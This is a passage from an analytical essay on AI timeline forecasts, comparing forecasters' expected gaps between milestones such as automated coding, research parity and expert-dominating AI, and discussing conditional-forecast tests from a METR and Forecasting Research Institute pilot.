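According to the AI Futures Project, that wait depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is when the Automated Coder arrives, and how quickly that taste then improves. A shortage of chips for experiments would lengthen the wait.

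In August, the group's three forecasters all estimated that a company's top researcher gets about four times as much from an experiment as the median researcher. They disagreed about how quickly AI's research taste improves, and Kokotajlo's estimate of the rate was about 30% higher than Lifland's. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median dates for the Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI were about a year apart. Lifland's were 2032 and January 2035, nearly three years apart.

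Some of the spacing comes from adjustments for things the model leaves out. In December, Lifland's version gave a 43% chance of superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder. He raised this to 60%, mainly because AI could also speed up chip production and the rest of the economy. In August, Halstead similarly capped the wait for top-expert-dominating AI at two, five or ten years in some runs. In a quarter of runs he also set a minimum wait of six months, in case real research has delays that nobody has thought to model.

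Subtracting one milestone's median from another's exaggerates how long a forecaster expects to wait between them. Greenblatt's medians for AI research parity and top-expert-dominating AI are 3.5 years apart, but if parity comes before 2035, his median for the wait is only about 1.75 years. The two figures differ because either step could take a very long time. Suppose the first milestone is equally likely to take 2, 4 or 10 years, and the second is equally likely to take another 1, 2 or 6. The median is 4 years for the first milestone and 2 years for the extra wait. The nine possible totals are 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 11, 12 and 16, so the median for reaching both is 8 years. Subtracting the medians therefore gives 4 years, twice the median wait.

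Greenblatt also expects a shorter wait if parity comes early, because the same conditions that bring it early would speed up later progress. His 3.5-year figure would therefore be a poor guide for a government that saw AI research reach parity in 2028.

The step from AI research to other kinds of expertise is more contentious. The AI Futures Project treats it as further progress in AI research, so it expects superhuman AI researchers to get there quickly. Suppose its forecasters gave a 65% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and a 50% chance of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of that year. If the researcher has to come first, then given its arrival in 2027, there would be a 77% chance (50 ÷ 65) of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of the year. Someone with those numbers would need little more than a forecast of the first milestone to forecast the second.

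Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines often dispute this step. They think progress in other fields will depend on things like data collection, which better AI researchers may not be able to speed up. METR's report was about AI research, so it gives these people no reason to change their minds. Two forecasters could both expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, while one expects top-expert-dominating AI in 2028 and the other in 2040.

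Benchmarks don't settle this disagreement either. Epoch AI notes that some people have longer timelines without expecting slower benchmark progress, because they think benchmark scores reveal less about how close human-level AI is. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, Erdil's company.

Forecasts diverge again when the milestone involves factories. Cotra and Greenblatt are only about a year apart on research parity, but more than two years apart on production. Greenblatt's production milestone also includes winning wars, which may explain some of the difference. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects research supremacy within a year of research parity. She thinks the resulting AI could learn physical skills from far less data than systems need today, so automating production would mainly require deploying it widely and building enough robots. Lee doubts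 that robots and factory know-how will come so easily, which is largely why he forecasts self-sufficient AI decades later.

### Which milestones change later forecasts

These disagreements suggest testing whether a milestone matters by assuming it has been reached and checking how much forecasts of later events change. If the forecasts hardly change, the milestone is of little use for predicting what comes next.

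The test needs conditional forecasts, which estimate the chance of one event if another happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional questions as a remaining challenge. If AI learns to answer them well, researchers could cheaply try the test on dozens of milestones.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried something close to this in a small pilot, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). They asked 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 superforecasters, how likely AI progress was to triple in speed, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The participants then answered again, assuming that AI had reached various milestones by 2027.

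| Assumption | Experts' median chance of threefold acceleration | Superforecasters' median chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

METR concluded that seeing how AI does on such projects would resolve most of the two groups' disagreement. The gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. By the simple version of the test, the milestone mattered for the superforecasters' forecasts but hardly at all for the experts'.

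That may make an important milestone look irrelevant if everyone already expects it. If an expert thinks the milestone is 90% likely, assuming it happens can raise a 20% forecast of acceleration to at most 22% (20% ÷ 90%). But the same expert might think acceleration almost impossible if the milestone did *not* happen. A better test compares the forecast if the milestone is reached with the forecast if it is missed.

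Both groups thought beating humans on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, would barely change their forecasts, and many already expected it by 2027. A consensus among a panel of experts that AI could replace human researchers would change them much more. If that happened, experts thought threefold acceleration more likely than not, although some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. This milestone does well on the test partly because it is close to the event it predicts, which also means it would give less warning.

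Participants in the pilot then forecast whether acceleration would lead to extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, or world energy use doubling or halving in a year. Without assuming acceleration, the experts' median was above 18% for each of the four events, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' forecasts by similar proportions, so the gap remained. An increase from 20% to 40% gives governments much more reason to prepare than an increase from 0.4% to 0.8%.

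The experts generally took threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were split on that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events. Acceleration in AI research therefore passes the test for the experts but arguably not for the superforecasters. Because there were so few participants, and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, the medians could easily have been different. The pilot also dates from August 2025, before most of the evidence that AI was speeding up research appeared.

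A milestone can pass the test without causing what follows. Some feats change forecasts only because they are evidence that AI is improving quickly. Banning AI from writing mathematical proofs, for example, might remove a useful signal without slowing anything dangerous. A regulator choosing what to restrict therefore needs to know why a milestone changes later forecasts.

### Milestones that blur as they come near

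A milestone can pass the test and still be hard to recognise. Some forecasters choose milestones for their consequences, such as the point when AI could take over from humanity, when half of all people are permanently unemployable, or when technology progresses twice as fast as it used to. Critics object that these events could come years apart and that each is vague. People might argue for years about whether AI could take over, or whether people without jobs are unemployable or merely unemployed. These milestones would then become less useful as they got closer, as has happened with AGI.

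The defence of vague milestones is that these forecasters want a deadline, such as the date by which researchers must have solved alignment or governments must have paused AI. If they forecast a precise event instead, they would also have to forecast how that event relates to the deadline. This is a good defence while the milestones are decades away.

This defence is weaker when the date is close. Suppose the acceleration at Anthropic, which METR put between 1.3 and 3, grew by half every year. Even if we knew that growth rate exactly, the range would leave about two years of uncertainty about when the acceleration passed 2, which is as long as the entire wait in some of the November forecasts.

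Mowshowitz accepts that recursive self-improvement will not begin at one exact moment, but still finds it useful to speak of a point when it has *clearly* begun. A forecaster could give one date for when it might reasonably be said to have started and another for when that would be hard to deny. Forecasters can also avoid the threshold by predicting a quantity on a fixed date, such as how much the leading company's research would slow on 1 January 2028 if its staff left. They would still need the company's data to score the forecast, but would not have to agree on which number counts as automation.
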